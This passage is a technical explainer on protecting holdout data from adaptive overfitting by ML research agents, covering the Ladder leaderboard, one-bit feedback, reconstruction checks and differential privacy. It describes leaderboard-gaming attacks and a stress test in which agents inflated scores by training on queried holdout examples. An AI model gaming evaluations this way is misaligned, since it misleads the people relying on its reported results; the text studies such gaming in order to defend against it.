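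There is little evidence that agents overfit enough to need rationing when a hidden holdout has thousands of independent examples and receives a few hundred queries. Rationing could still matter there if the decision depends on a few tenths of a point. The need for it is less clear when the hidden holdout is small and the search is long, because none of these experiments had a single agent make thousands of queries against a few hundred hidden examples.

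## The Ladder leaderboard: releasing a score only when it clearly improves

An agent can still overfit to rounded scores, as the majority vote showed. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine learning contests, also limits how often a new score appears, and this limit matters more than the number of decimals.

### Three kinds of coarse answer

Whoever runs the queried holdout can *round* every score, for instance to the nearest percentage point. They can set a *fixed pass mark*, such as 80% accuracy, and report only whether a candidate reached it. Or they can require a *margin over the previous best*, so that the agent gets a new score only when a candidate beats the last released score by, say, one point, and otherwise sees the old score again.

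With rounding or a fixed pass mark, the thousandth answer can reveal as much as the first if the agent's models score close to a boundary. A fixed mark also gives little help in a search, because an agent whose candidates all pass or all fail can't tell which is best. If a model must instead beat the last released score by a set margin, the threshold rises with each success. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an agent that needs a one-point gain for each new score can get only about 100 scores, however many queries it makes.

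The difference is visible in the number of possible transcripts. A *transcript* is the full sequence of answers an agent has received from the queried holdout. If there are N possible transcripts, the one the agent receives reveals at most log₂ N bits about the held-out examples.

| Answer to each query | Limit after 1,000 queries | Limit after 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Score rounded to a whole point | 6,658 bits | 66,582 bits |
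| Pass or fail against a fixed mark | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Whole-point score, new only after a one-point gain | About 480 bits | About 800 bits |

### The algorithm

Blum and Hardt describe the Ladder in terms of loss, which for a classifier can simply be the share of wrong answers, so lower is better. It works as follows:

1. Choose a margin η, and set the current best loss to infinity so that the first model always gets a score.
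2. Measure each new model's loss on the queried holdout.
3. If that loss is lower than the last released value by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, release the old value again.

Here is a run with a margin of 0.01:

| Query | Loss on the holdout | Loss needed for a new release | Released value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | Any | 0.25 |
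| 2 | 0.246 | Below 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.238 | Below 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.239 | Below 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.221 | Below 0.23 | 0.22 |

After the second answer, the agent knows only that its model's loss was at least 0.24. The model was slightly better than the first one, but a much worse model would have received the same answer.

The threshold for releasing a score depends on the last released value, so small gains can add up, but only if the agent keeps unconfirmed changes. For example, if it keeps the change behind the second model and then finds another improvement of 0.008, the combined gain is large enough to release a new score.

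Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, points out that rounding alone creates a margin. If the leaderboard shows the best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η, a new model has to gain about half a step before the display changes. This simpler version gives the same five answers in the example. A loss of 0.244 on the second query would have changed the simpler version's display to 0.24 but left the Ladder's at 0.25, because 0.244 does not beat 0.25 by a full 0.01.

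### Leaderboard error

The Ladder's guarantee concerns *leaderboard error*, which measures how far the released values stray from the best true loss so far. Write R_t for the value released after query t and f₁, …, f_k for the k models. The leaderboard error is then the largest gap at any point in the run:

max over t ≤ k of | (lowest true loss among f₁, …, f_t) − R_t |

Suppose the five models above had true losses of 0.255, 0.240, 0.245, 0.230 and 0.228. After each submission, the best true loss so far would be 0.255, 0.240, 0.240, 0.230 and 0.228, and the released values would differ from it by 0.005, 0.010, 0, 0.010 and 0.008. The leaderboard error is the largest of these differences, 0.010. The third model had a worse true loss than the second, so the definition does not require an accurate score for it.

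Scoring every model accurately would be a more ambitious goal. Blum and Hardt cite a result that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can do this for more than roughly n² adaptively chosen models, where n is the number of held-out examples. With 5,000 examples, the limit is around 25 million models, so it hardly affects the searches described so far.

The better reason for the narrower goal is that a search often needs nothing more. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the "leaderboard principle": researchers care only whether a model improved on the previous best. The principle fits an agent that keeps only the changes that improve its score, but it fits less well if the agent also needs to measure how much a failed change hurt, since the Ladder never reports that.

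### Few releases, few transcripts

The proof assumes that the agent chooses models by a fixed rule, so the same training data, random seeds and earlier answers always lead it to submit the same next model. Its possible submissions then form a tree. The first model is the root, and each possible answer opens a branch that leads to another model. The walk-through *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* explains that the rule and the Ladder together determine this tree before anyone draws the held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to every model in the tree, even though it did not apply directly to the adaptively chosen twelfth model in the earlier example.

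The last step is to count the models in the tree. The released loss can only fall, and each fall is at least η, so it can change only about 1/η times. A list of the queries at which the value changed, with the new values, is enough to describe a transcript. Blum and Hardt show that (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits suffice to identify any model in the tree.

A union bound over the whole tree completes the argument. Bertran and colleagues state the general form: if a model depends on the holdout only through one of N possible descriptions, then with probability at least 1 − δ its score is off by no more than

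ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

This is the formula for models fixed in advance, with the number of possible descriptions in place of the number of models. The Ladder's coarseness adds at most η to the error, so the released value is within ε + η of the best true loss.

Choosing the margin is a compromise. A wide margin hides real progress, while a narrow one allows more releases and so makes the tree larger. The sum ε + η is smallest, up to constants, when the two are about equal. That happens when η³ is proportional to log(kn)/n, which gives the Ladder's upper bound:

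leaderboard error = O( (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) ).

The number of queries appears only inside the logarithm, so the error bound grows slowly as a search gets longer. But for holdouts of ordinary size, the guarantee is too weak to help choose between models that differ by one point. With 5,000 examples and 1,000 queries, the best margin is about 4 points, and the counting argument then guarantees an error of no more than about 15 points with 95% confidence. With 10,000 queries, the bound rises to about 17 points. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, it was 3.3 points.

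The guarantee also assumes one Ladder per agent, and it weakens if an agent can collect answers through several accounts.

### The gap between the bounds

Blum and Hardt prove the lower bound mentioned earlier, of order √(log k / n), by hiding one slightly better model among k. All the others have a true loss of 0.5, and this one has 0.5 − ε. The score on an accurate leaderboard would drop when the better model was submitted, which would identify it. But n examples aren't enough to pick out one model among k unless ε is at least of order √(log k / n).

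Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples at the square-root rate and a million at the cube-root rate. Zheng considers a million impossible for most contests, and asks why an organiser who had that many examples would not give them to contestants for training. With constants and logarithms included, Zheng's simplified Ladder needs about 7 million examples for 1,000 queries.

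Zheng also noted that the Ladder might do better than its bound, since nobody had found an attack that did as much damage as the bound allows. Hardt (2017) described one in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. The ordinary majority-vote attack stalls once its random guesses stop beating the best score so far. An agent that already knows the answers to some easy examples can get them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few at a time, so that its next random guesses are again good enough to earn a new score.

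Each release uses up at least one margin's worth of the easy examples, so with a margin of η the agent gets about 1/η useful scores. A majority vote over that many lists gains on the order of √(1/(ηn)). Narrowing the margin makes the leaderboard more precise but gives the agent more votes. The vote's gain and the margin are about equal when η is about n^(−1/3), which is the cube-root rate again.

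Hardt proves that no leaderboard can beat the cube-root rate if its released scores stay within 1/(2√n) of the exact ones. The paper counts the Ladder among such leaderboards, but the scores from a Ladder that rounds to a margin of n^(−1/3) can differ from the exact ones by more than 1/(2√n), so the theorem strictly covers only versions that round finely.

Adding random noise to both the comparison and the released score avoids this limit. Hardt proves that this "Shaky Ladder" has an error of order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. An error of 0.01 would then take about 100,000 examples, ignoring constants as well.

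Designing a more accurate leaderboard is difficult because an agent can use an accurate leaderboard to find the loss of any model, even one that does not improve on the best score. The agent mixes the model with a known offset and lowers the mixture's loss step by step until the leaderboard releases a new score, from which it can calculate the model's own loss. A better leaderboard would therefore also improve the best known method for answering a small number of arbitrary adaptive queries, a problem on which progress had stalled. Hardt nevertheless conjectures that the square-root rate is achievable.

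### Letting the data set the margin

The theory suggests a margin of several points for a holdout of a few thousand examples, which would hide nearly every improvement an agent makes late in a search. It is also hard to choose one margin that suits both the early and late stages of a contest. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a "parameter-free" Ladder without a set margin, which is the version they tested.

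For each of the n held-out examples, the Ladder takes the difference between the new model's loss and the previous best model's loss, then computes the standard deviation s of these differences. It releases a new score only if the new model's average loss is lower by more than s/√n, which is one standard error of the difference. It rounds the released loss to the nearest 1/n, which leaves accuracy unchanged because accuracy on n examples is already a multiple of 1/n.

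Comparing two models example by example narrows the required margin when the models are alike. On 4,000 examples, the gap must be at least 0.5 percentage points if the models differ in correctness on 10% of the examples, but only 0.22 points if they differ on 2%. This suits a research agent, whose successive candidates are often small edits of the same program.

The rule amounts to a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level. A model that was no better than the previous best, and was designed without using earlier scores, would pass about 15% of the time by luck. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test "primarily heuristic". The models do depend on earlier scores, which invalidates the calculation behind the test, and the Ladder repeats the test without correcting for the number of attempts. The cube-root guarantee applies only to the version with a set margin, and the parameter-free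 version has no comparable proof.

In the earlier example of honest hill-climbing, 50 useless edits, each affecting 16 of 4,000 examples, produced a false gain of 2 points when the agent saw exact scores. With the parameter-free Ladder's threshold of one standard error, an edit has to correct at least six more answers than it spoils to earn a new score. About five of the 50 do so by luck, and the false gain falls to about 0.9 points if the agent drops every edit that earns no new score.

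A deliberate attacker can do far more damage. Zheng starts with a list of predictions that is half 1s and half 0s, then swaps a single 1 with a single 0 in each new submission. When both changed answers are right, the loss falls by 2/n. This exceeds the margin, which has shrunk to about 1.4/n because the two lists differ on only two examples, so the Ladder releases the new score. Repeated swaps can keep raising the score, up to 100% if exactly half of the true labels are 1s. The attack requires control over individual predictions, but the weakness it exploits is general, because the margin shrinks with the size of the edit.

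### Random labels and real submissions

In the boosting test, the majority vote described earlier, on 4,000 random labels, the parameter-free Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. This was so even though Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to the Ladder by counting only the votes of lists that had lowered the released loss. Few lists do this, because only six or seven of 400 successive random lists can be expected to set a new record, and the margin rejects some of those. Kaggle's method did worse than the Ladder even when its scores were rounded to steps of 0.0158.

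The other experiment used real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. Blum and Hardt could process 1,785 of the 1,830 submissions, which came from 200 teams. They replayed these through the parameter-free Ladder and recomputed the public leaderboard, based on 3,600 test items, and the private one, based on 8,400.

The rankings hardly changed. In the top ten of the private leaderboard, the sixth and eighth entries swapped places, and on the public leaderboard only the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order. These moves were too small to mean much. When the researchers compared the leading public entry with each of the next nine on the private data, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after a correction for multiple tests.

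The replay is good evidence that the Ladder can rank a given set of submissions without much changing their order. It can't show whether contestants would have built equally good models under the Ladder, because they had seen Kaggle's full scores and chosen each new submission in response. If most of their attempts had returned an unchanged score, they would have submitted different models. Some might have wasted weeks on changes that full scores would have ruled out, and others might have stopped adjusting their models to noise in the scores.

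The contest also showed no overfitting for the Ladder to prevent. Losses on the public items were, if anything, slightly higher than on the private ones. Blum and Hardt hoped to see the Ladder used in a live contest, and wondered whether requiring a significant improvement might even encourage better submissions.

### A live contest on drug binding

DREAM, which runs prediction contests in biomedicine, took up the idea. Its test sets are often small and hard to replace, since they may come from a single clinical trial. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) shows that contestants can still overfit the Ladder when the holdout is small. Each new release confirms that the latest change helped on those particular examples, so a patient attacker can accumulate such changes. A stricter significance level reduces this overfitting because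 the released score then changes less often and by larger amounts.

They also proposed LadderBoot, a variant that keeps the improvement rule but blurs the released score by averaging it over a few random resamples of the held-out examples. For scores that are not simple averages over examples, such as correlations, they replaced the significance test with one based on resampling. This lets more contests use the method, but the Ladder's proof does not cover this version.

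A modified form of LadderBoot ran in a contest on predicting how strongly drug-like compounds bind to kinases, a family of proteins involved in many cancers. Cichońska, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors*, report that the first round's test set had 430 measurements. In an additional round, "Round 1b", teams could submit once a day for 60 days. The software resampled each new submission and the team's previous one 10,000 times, and returned an updated score only if the Bayes factor, which measures the evidence for an improvement, exceeded 3.

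The test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues describe requires a new submission to win in more than three quarters of the resamples. This is somewhat less strict than the parameter-free Ladder, whose threshold corresponds to about 85%. The organisers evidently preferred to give teams more feedback, and relied on the blurred scores and the limit of 60 submissions for further protection.

The contest shows that a Ladder-style leaderboard is practical for real teams, but no comparison group received exact scores. The 20 teams that entered both main rounds made better predictions in the second, which used new compounds, but their gains were not significant once Cichońska and colleagues compared them with a baseline model. The baseline's results suggested that the second test set was slightly easier.

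## One-bit feedback: telling the agent only whether it improved

Bertran and colleagues used research agents to run the comparison that the drug-binding contest lacked. Some agents saw the exact score of every model they submitted, and others learned only whether a model had beaten their previous best. The agents with one-bit answers did at least as well as the others on all eight tasks, measured on data that neither group could query. This is the most direct test so far of how much guidance agents lose when the answers become coarser, and taken at face value, it means they lose almost nothing.

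### Two limits instead of a margin

In the *one-bit ladder*, a program scores each submitted model on the queried holdout, compares the score with the best so far, and returns either "improved" or "did not improve". The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to compare it with. Before the run, the experimenters set a maximum number of queries, T, and a maximum number of improvements, K. The run ends when the agent reaches either limit. Bertran and colleagues chose T = 50 and K = 7.

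Blum and Hardt's Ladder releases a rounded score, requires a margin and allows any number of queries. The one-bit ladder never releases a number and has no margin. The two mechanisms give different answers to the five models from the earlier example:

| Query | Loss on the holdout | Ladder with a margin of 0.01 | One-bit ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.25 | Improved |
| 2 | 0.246 | 0.25 | Improved |
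| 3 | 0.238 | 0.24 | Improved |
| 4 | 0.239 | 0.24 | Did not improve |
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.22 | Improved |

On the second query, the one-bit ladder reports a small gain that the Ladder does not report. The one-bit ladder would report a gain even if the new model got only one more example right out of 5,000. The agent never learns how large a gain was, or how far a failed candidate fell short.

Without a margin, an agent could collect thousands of tiny improvements, so the cap K has to limit them instead. In the earlier example of honest hill-climbing, about 20 of 50 useless edits raised the score by luck, for a false gain of 2 points. With K = 7, the starting model uses up one improvement and six lucky edits use up the rest. The run stops after about 16 queries with a false gain of about 0.6 points, but the agent then can't test any better ideas it might have had later.

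Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced the underlying idea in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their method, SparseValidate, lets an analyst ask any yes-or-no question about a holdout, such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a certain level. They also showed that k bits of earlier answers can raise the probability of a misleading result by a factor of at most 2^k. As with the Ladder, k stays small when improvements are rare, and in the one-bit ladder K limits the number of improvements.

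### The error bound

The proof counts transcripts, as the proof for the Ladder did. Here that means counting the strings of answers that could lead to the model behind the j-th improvement. The first answer is always "improved", and the other j − 1 improvements can fall on any of the remaining T − 1 queries. The number of possibilities is therefore

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Bertran and colleagues divide the tolerated failure probability δ equally among the K improvements, so δ_j = δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every improved model is then within

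ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

of its true score. For T = 50, K = 7, 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Improvement | Possible answer strings, N_j | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

The number of strings grows to almost 14 million, but the error bound only doubles. Longer runs also raise the bound only slightly. With 1,000 queries and the same seven improvements, the bound is 6.4 points, compared with about 15 points for the original Ladder at its best margin. The one-bit ladder's bound is lower mainly because it allows far fewer improvements.

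The experimenters have to choose both limits before the run. If they set K after seeing how many improvements there were, they would be counting the wrong set of transcripts. They can record the exact scores, but the agent must not see them while the search continues.

There are about 16 million possible transcripts, so a whole run reveals at most 24 bits about the held-out examples. Fifty exact accuracies on 5,000 examples could reveal up to 614 bits, and the same counting argument would then allow an error of about 21 points. Most of this difference comes from replacing scores with yes-or-no answers. Even without the limit on improvements, 50 such answers could reveal at most 49 bits, and the bound would be 6.1 points. These figures are all upper limits, and exact scores reveal much less than 614 bits in practice because similar models score within a narrow range.

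### Eight tasks, with and without scores

The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus running in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Each agent edited a training program, ran it and read the feedback. Its instructions were to keep edits that improved the result, undo those that didn't, and complete at least 15 rounds. The prompt was deliberately neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." On tasks that needed graphics processors, each training run lasted at most five to ten minutes.

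Five of the tasks were classification problems:

- predicting from US survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000
- sorting synthetic gene-expression profiles into classes
- judging whether film reviews are positive
- recognising the objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images
- recognising the objects in ImageNet

The other three tasks were modelling English text, training an image generator and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. For most tasks, the researchers randomly split the standard evaluation data into a queried holdout and an untouched test set of equal size. They ran each task three times with exact scores and three times with one-bit answers.

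On the untouched data, the one-bit agents matched or slightly outperformed the others on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues conclude that much of the useful information in a score is coarse. They think the agents were often choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

Results from three of the tasks fit this explanation. On gene profiles, the first models of the agents with exact scores were right on 57% of the untouched data, while the one-bit agents' final models were right on 75% of the queried data. The corresponding figures were 78% and 82% for income cases, and 91% and 94% for film reviews. In searches that gain between 3 and 18 points, an agent can improve considerably without knowing whether one step was worth 0.4 points or 0.6.

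Unlike in Blum and Hardt's replay of Kaggle submissions, the agents in this experiment chose their next models in response to coarse answers. But as in the replay, even exact scores did not lead to overfitting, and the queried and untouched scores of the agents that received them rose together on every task. The comparison therefore measures how much one-bit answers lower scores when there is no overfitting to prevent, but it can't show whether they would prevent overfitting. With only three runs of each kind, it could also have missed a drop of a few tenths of a point.

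The one-bit runs do come with a guarantee, which for the classification tasks is tighter than the bound above. Because Hoeffding's inequality is too cautious for accurate models, Bertran and colleagues used a bound that takes the measured accuracy p into account. It accepts every true accuracy μ for which

n · [ p·ln(p/μ) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − μ)) ] ≤ ln(2N_j/δ_j).

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as μ moves away from p. The final model scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, and the interval for its true accuracy is 91.4% to 95.9%.

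| Task | Queried examples | Improvements | Final accuracy | Margin from Hoeffding | Tighter margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |

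Across all the improvements on these tasks, the tighter margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. Queried and untouched scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points, which was within the margins in all five cases. Margins this size are narrow enough to confirm that a search made real progress overall, but too wide to separate two finalists half a point apart. The other three tasks have no such guarantee, because their error measures are not averages of right and wrong answers.

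### Rebuilding models from 32 tokens

A second experiment restricted the search's output instead of its input. Bertran and colleagues suspected that research agents rarely overfit because the strategies they find are simple to describe. A strategy that fits into one line can't contain much detail about particular held-out examples.

To test this, they took 41 checkpoints, each a model that had set a new best score in a search with exact scores. For each checkpoint:

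1. One agent read the full record of the search and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.
2. Other agents checked the description against the original code and tried writing a program from it, to find gaps before the text became final.
3. A new agent received only the description, the training data and some starter code. It built the model without ever seeing a held-out score.
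4. The researchers scored the rebuilt model on the queried holdout. It passed if its score was within 5%, in relative terms, of the original's.

Of the 41 models rebuilt from 32-token descriptions, 38 passed, and doubling the length to 64 tokens gave the same number. All three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short descriptions omitted important details. One 64-token description for the film reviews contains little more than the name of a standard pretrained language model, a learning rate and a batch size.

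The 5% tolerance makes this result look stronger than it is. The researchers also had agents build models without a description, and these scored 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on the income task. The best models scored roughly 94% and 82%, so the models built without a description were within 5% and would apparently have passed on both tasks. The gene-expression task provides more convincing evidence. Models rebuilt without a description averaged 62%, far below the final models, while all four rebuilt from descriptions passed.

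A short text also doesn't guarantee much by itself. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens could carry about 530 bits, over twenty times as many as a transcript of one-bit feedback. For 5,000 examples, the error bound from the counting argument would then be 19 points. The descriptions are therefore better evidence of what the agents' strategies were like than of how far any one score can be trusted.

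### Checking whether overfitted models can be rebuilt

If a strategy's advantage comes from the particular held-out examples, a new agent that has never seen them should be unable to recover it. Bertran and colleagues could check this with the stress test described earlier, which let agents open the queried examples. Some of its holdouts were tiny. CIFAR-10 had 200 queried images, a tenth of them mislabeled, and ImageNet had five images for each of 100 classes.

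New agents tried to rebuild each of the 102 checkpointed models from a description of at most 128 tokens. None of the 38 overfitted models passed the 5% test, while 58 of the other 64 did. Treating a failed rebuild as a sign of overfitting therefore identified every overfitted model, with six false alarms.

This is a useful check for one kind of cheating, but the stress test made that kind easy to catch. The agents had overfitted by training on the queried examples, which an agent without those examples can't do, however good the description is.

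False gains that build up through repeated queries would be harder to detect. A few lucky settings, or even a lucky random seed, fit easily into 128 tokens. The new agent would copy them, and its model would also score too high on the same holdout. In the hill-climbing example, the false gain was 2 points on a score of 92%, so a rebuilt model without it would still have passed. Bertran and colleagues say they did not set out to model every subtle form of overuse.

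### Did the agents need the answers?

Agents that ignore their feedback would do equally well with exact scores, single bits or no answers at all. This explanation would have been plausible a year earlier. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) tested language models on choosing the next scientific experiment from previous results. Its tests with randomised feedback showed that both open and proprietary models were insensitive to experimental results.

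More recent models do use their results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), language models picked genes to test in successive rounds of a gene-editing screen. Every model did worse when the researchers removed the labels showing which earlier picks had been hits.

Bertran and colleagues had no group of agents that searched without answers, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* They had a language model write 80 successive versions of a program that coordinates calls to another model. On the two question-answering benchmarks for which they plot progress, the versions stayed fairly poor and improved little when the search had no feedback. With scores from a random part of the 300 search questions, the versions were nearly as good as with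 scores from all of them, so in this search the precision of the feedback mattered much less than having feedback at all.

Luo and colleagues also found that choosing the final winner requires more precise scores than guiding the search. The one-bit ladder meets this requirement because the program compares exact scores internally and hides them only from the agent.

How much feedback an agent needs also depends on what it already knows. In *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), language models revised instructions and short programs over several rounds. Without feedback, the model scored 100% on a date-format task but zero on sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories, because the category names appeared only in the feedback. The best method on the sorting task reached 86% by showing the model up to four of its mistakes per round, with the correct answers. Telling the model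 only whether it had improved each round could hardly have conveyed the 12 names.

In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the agents got that sort of detail from the training data, which they could study freely. They needed the bit from the holdout only to decide which version to build on. Yang and Shi's results suggest that this is the most valuable thing to know. Building on the best version so far, instead of revising the original every time, raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across seven tasks.

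Exact scores can be poor guidance too when an agent sees nothing else. In *MoMHa* (2026), an agent improving a text-classification system reached 41% accuracy when it saw only scores, and 57% when it saw full records of what the system had done on each example, probably because the records showed which step had failed. Such records would reveal far too much if they came from the queried holdout, but they can come from other data. The optimiser in *VERSE* reads complete records of its training tasks. For validation tasks, it sees the accuracy and which tasks its edits fixed or broke, but never their content.

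### Where exact scores could matter more

The agents' instructions may have made exact scores look less useful than they are. Both groups had to keep an edit if it improved the result and undo it otherwise, a rule that needs only one bit. Agents with exact scores could use the extra information when deciding what to try next, but the rule itself ignored it. *GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of loop discards partly successful ideas too early. Its method instead keeps a population of promising versions and records how well each performed. With the same computing budget, all three variants of the method beat the standard loop and kept finding improvements after it had settled on one solution. An agent can't rank the rejected versions if it knows only that they failed to beat the best one, so a fair test of exact scores would include a search designed to use them.

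The runs were also short. In the one-bit runs summarised in the table, the search reached its limit of seven improvements on four of the five tasks, so these runs can't show what would have happened later. Improvements become harder to find as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found that in public logs of automated research, 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on.

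The share of trials that improve the score can fall much further. In the longest search by Ning and colleagues, only 36 of 900 trials were improvements, and together they cut the loss by just 0.81%. When 4% of the answers are "improved", each answer carries about a quarter of a bit on average. An agent with exact scores could still learn which of the other 96% came close. In another of their tasks, agents tried to train an image classifier faster while keeping its accuracy at 96% or more. One trial was fast enough but fell slightly short on accuracy. The agents saw the size of the shortfall, and a later trial fixed it by changing the warm-up phase of training. One-bit feedback would not have distinguished that near miss from any other failure.

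But much of the useful feedback in those searches was not about held-out data. When Ning and colleagues hid the record of earlier trials but still showed agents the best score so far, 61.5% of trials ran over the time limit for evaluation, compared with 19.0% when agents had the record. Run times, file sizes and crash reports can help an agent avoid such failures. An experimenter who rations scores can usually share all of these, unless a program makes them depend on the held-out labels.

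The size of the holdout probably matters most. The queried holdouts for the classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, so an answer of "improved" usually reflected more than chance. If two equally good models differ in correctness on 5% of the examples, chance moves the difference between their scores by about 0.3 points on 5,000 examples, but by 1.6 points on 200. On the smaller set, an agent that sees exact scores can distrust a gain of half a point and build on a gain of six, while an agent with one-bit feedback is told "improved" in both cases.

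The guarantee becomes weak for small holdouts, which are also where the earlier evidence gave the best reasons for rationing. *VERSE* used 50 validation tasks. For a holdout of that size, the one-bit ladder's bound would be 47 percentage points with 50 queries and seven improvements.

All the agents in the comparison belonged to one model family, and most of the datasets were public and famous. A model trained on hundreds of papers about CIFAR-10 has already learned which methods work on it, and may need only occasional confirmation. The one-bit agents also did about as well as the others on the synthetic gene-expression data, which no papers discuss. This is some evidence that one-bit feedback can be enough without prior knowledge of the dataset, but it comes from a single task.

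Public datasets also weaken the guarantee, which assumes that the agent knows nothing about the held-out examples except what it learns from the answers. Bertran and colleagues doubt that their agents had memorised the data, because the agents improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and because the rebuilt models got worse when the descriptions were too short. They also banned pretrained models in their ImageNet experiments.

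Neither reason rules out a subtler leak. Researchers have spent years choosing methods by their scores on the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet evaluation images, and language models learn those methods from the researchers' papers. The queried and untouched halves both came from these images, so comparing their scores would not reveal any bias from that history. Results on the re-created ImageNet test set suggest that the bias is small. Bertran and colleagues propose testing agents on data collected after the model's training ended, which would remove the doubt.

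## Added noise and the reusable holdout

The guarantees for the Ladder and the one-bit ladder come from counting the transcripts an agent could receive. The scoring program can instead protect the holdout by adding enough random noise to each score to hide what any single held-out example contributed. The agent still gets a number for every model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that such noise can keep answers reliable even when each query depends on the earlier ones.

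### Differential privacy

The method comes from research on confidential records, where a published statistic should give away almost nothing about any one person. Take two holdouts, S and S′, that differ in a single example. A scoring program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, every way of choosing queries and every set E of possible transcripts,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

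With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, replacing one example changes the probability of any transcript by at most about 1%. A small positive δ allows for rare exceptions. Exact scores do not meet this standard. If replacing one example lowers the number of right answers from 4,500 to 4,499, the program gives an answer that was impossible before.

Noise fixes this by making the two cases hard to tell apart. On 5,000 examples, changing one example moves the accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Suppose the program adds Laplace noise with an average size of 1 point. The density of Laplace noise is highest at zero and falls exponentially on either side. Shifting this distribution by 0.02 points changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.02, so one answer has an ε of 0.02.

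An agent can't overfit such answers by much, on average. For δ = 0, the argument has four steps:

1. Replace one held-out example with a new one from the same population. The probability of each transcript changes by a factor of at most e^ε.
2. The agent knows the holdout only through the transcript, so the probability that it builds any particular model changes by no more than that factor either.
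3. The final model's chance of being right on the old example is therefore at most e^ε times its chance of being right on an example that was never in the holdout.
4. This holds for every held-out example, so the expected holdout score is at most e^ε times the expected true score.

For ε = 0.02, the average overfitting gap is at most about 2 points. This bound holds however the agent uses its answers, so it covers the majority vote as well as honest hill-climbing. But ε here is the privacy loss for the whole transcript, and that loss adds up over queries.

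Even when the average gap is bounded, an occasional gap can be large. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) prove a bound that holds with high probability. Their proof considers replacing the holdout, after the last answer, with one drawn at random from all those that could have produced the same transcript, each weighted by its probability given that transcript. The answers stay the same, and they must be about as accurate for the new holdout as for the old one. They must therefore lie close to the average score over all these holdouts. Differential privacy keeps that average close to the true score, because the transcript contains little information about any one example.

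The total error thus has two main parts, the noise itself and an overfitting term of e^ε − 1. More noise increases the first and reduces the second.

### Noise that was already there

Scores also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with protection. *Sampling error* arises because the holdout is a finite sample. For a model with 90% accuracy, it has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on 5,000 examples. *Training randomness* arises because the same program, run with another random seed, produces a slightly different model. The three kinds of variation respond differently to repetition:

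| What the agent repeats | Added noise | Training randomness | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the same model on the same examples | New | Same | Same |
| Retrains, then scores on the same examples | New | New | Nearly the same |
| Scores the same model on new examples | New | Same | New |

To protect the holdout, the program has to compute the score and then add noise drawn independently of the data. Sampling error can't protect the holdout, because it is what an agent overfits. Training randomness doesn't help much either. It changes which model the agent submits, but the program still reports that model's exact score, which reveals as much about the held-out examples as any other exact score.

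### The Thresholdout algorithm

Adding noise to every score is wasteful if the agent already has a good estimate. Thresholdout, the "reusable holdout" that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, releases information about the holdout only when the training score is misleading. The agent can use the training data freely. Whoever runs the holdout chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and adds some noise to T before the first query. For each candidate, the program then does the following:

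1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. It computes the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout.
3. It checks whether the two differ by more than the noisy threshold, with fresh noise added for this comparison.
4. If they don't, it returns the training score and charges nothing.
5. If they do, it returns the holdout score plus fresh noise, takes 1 off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

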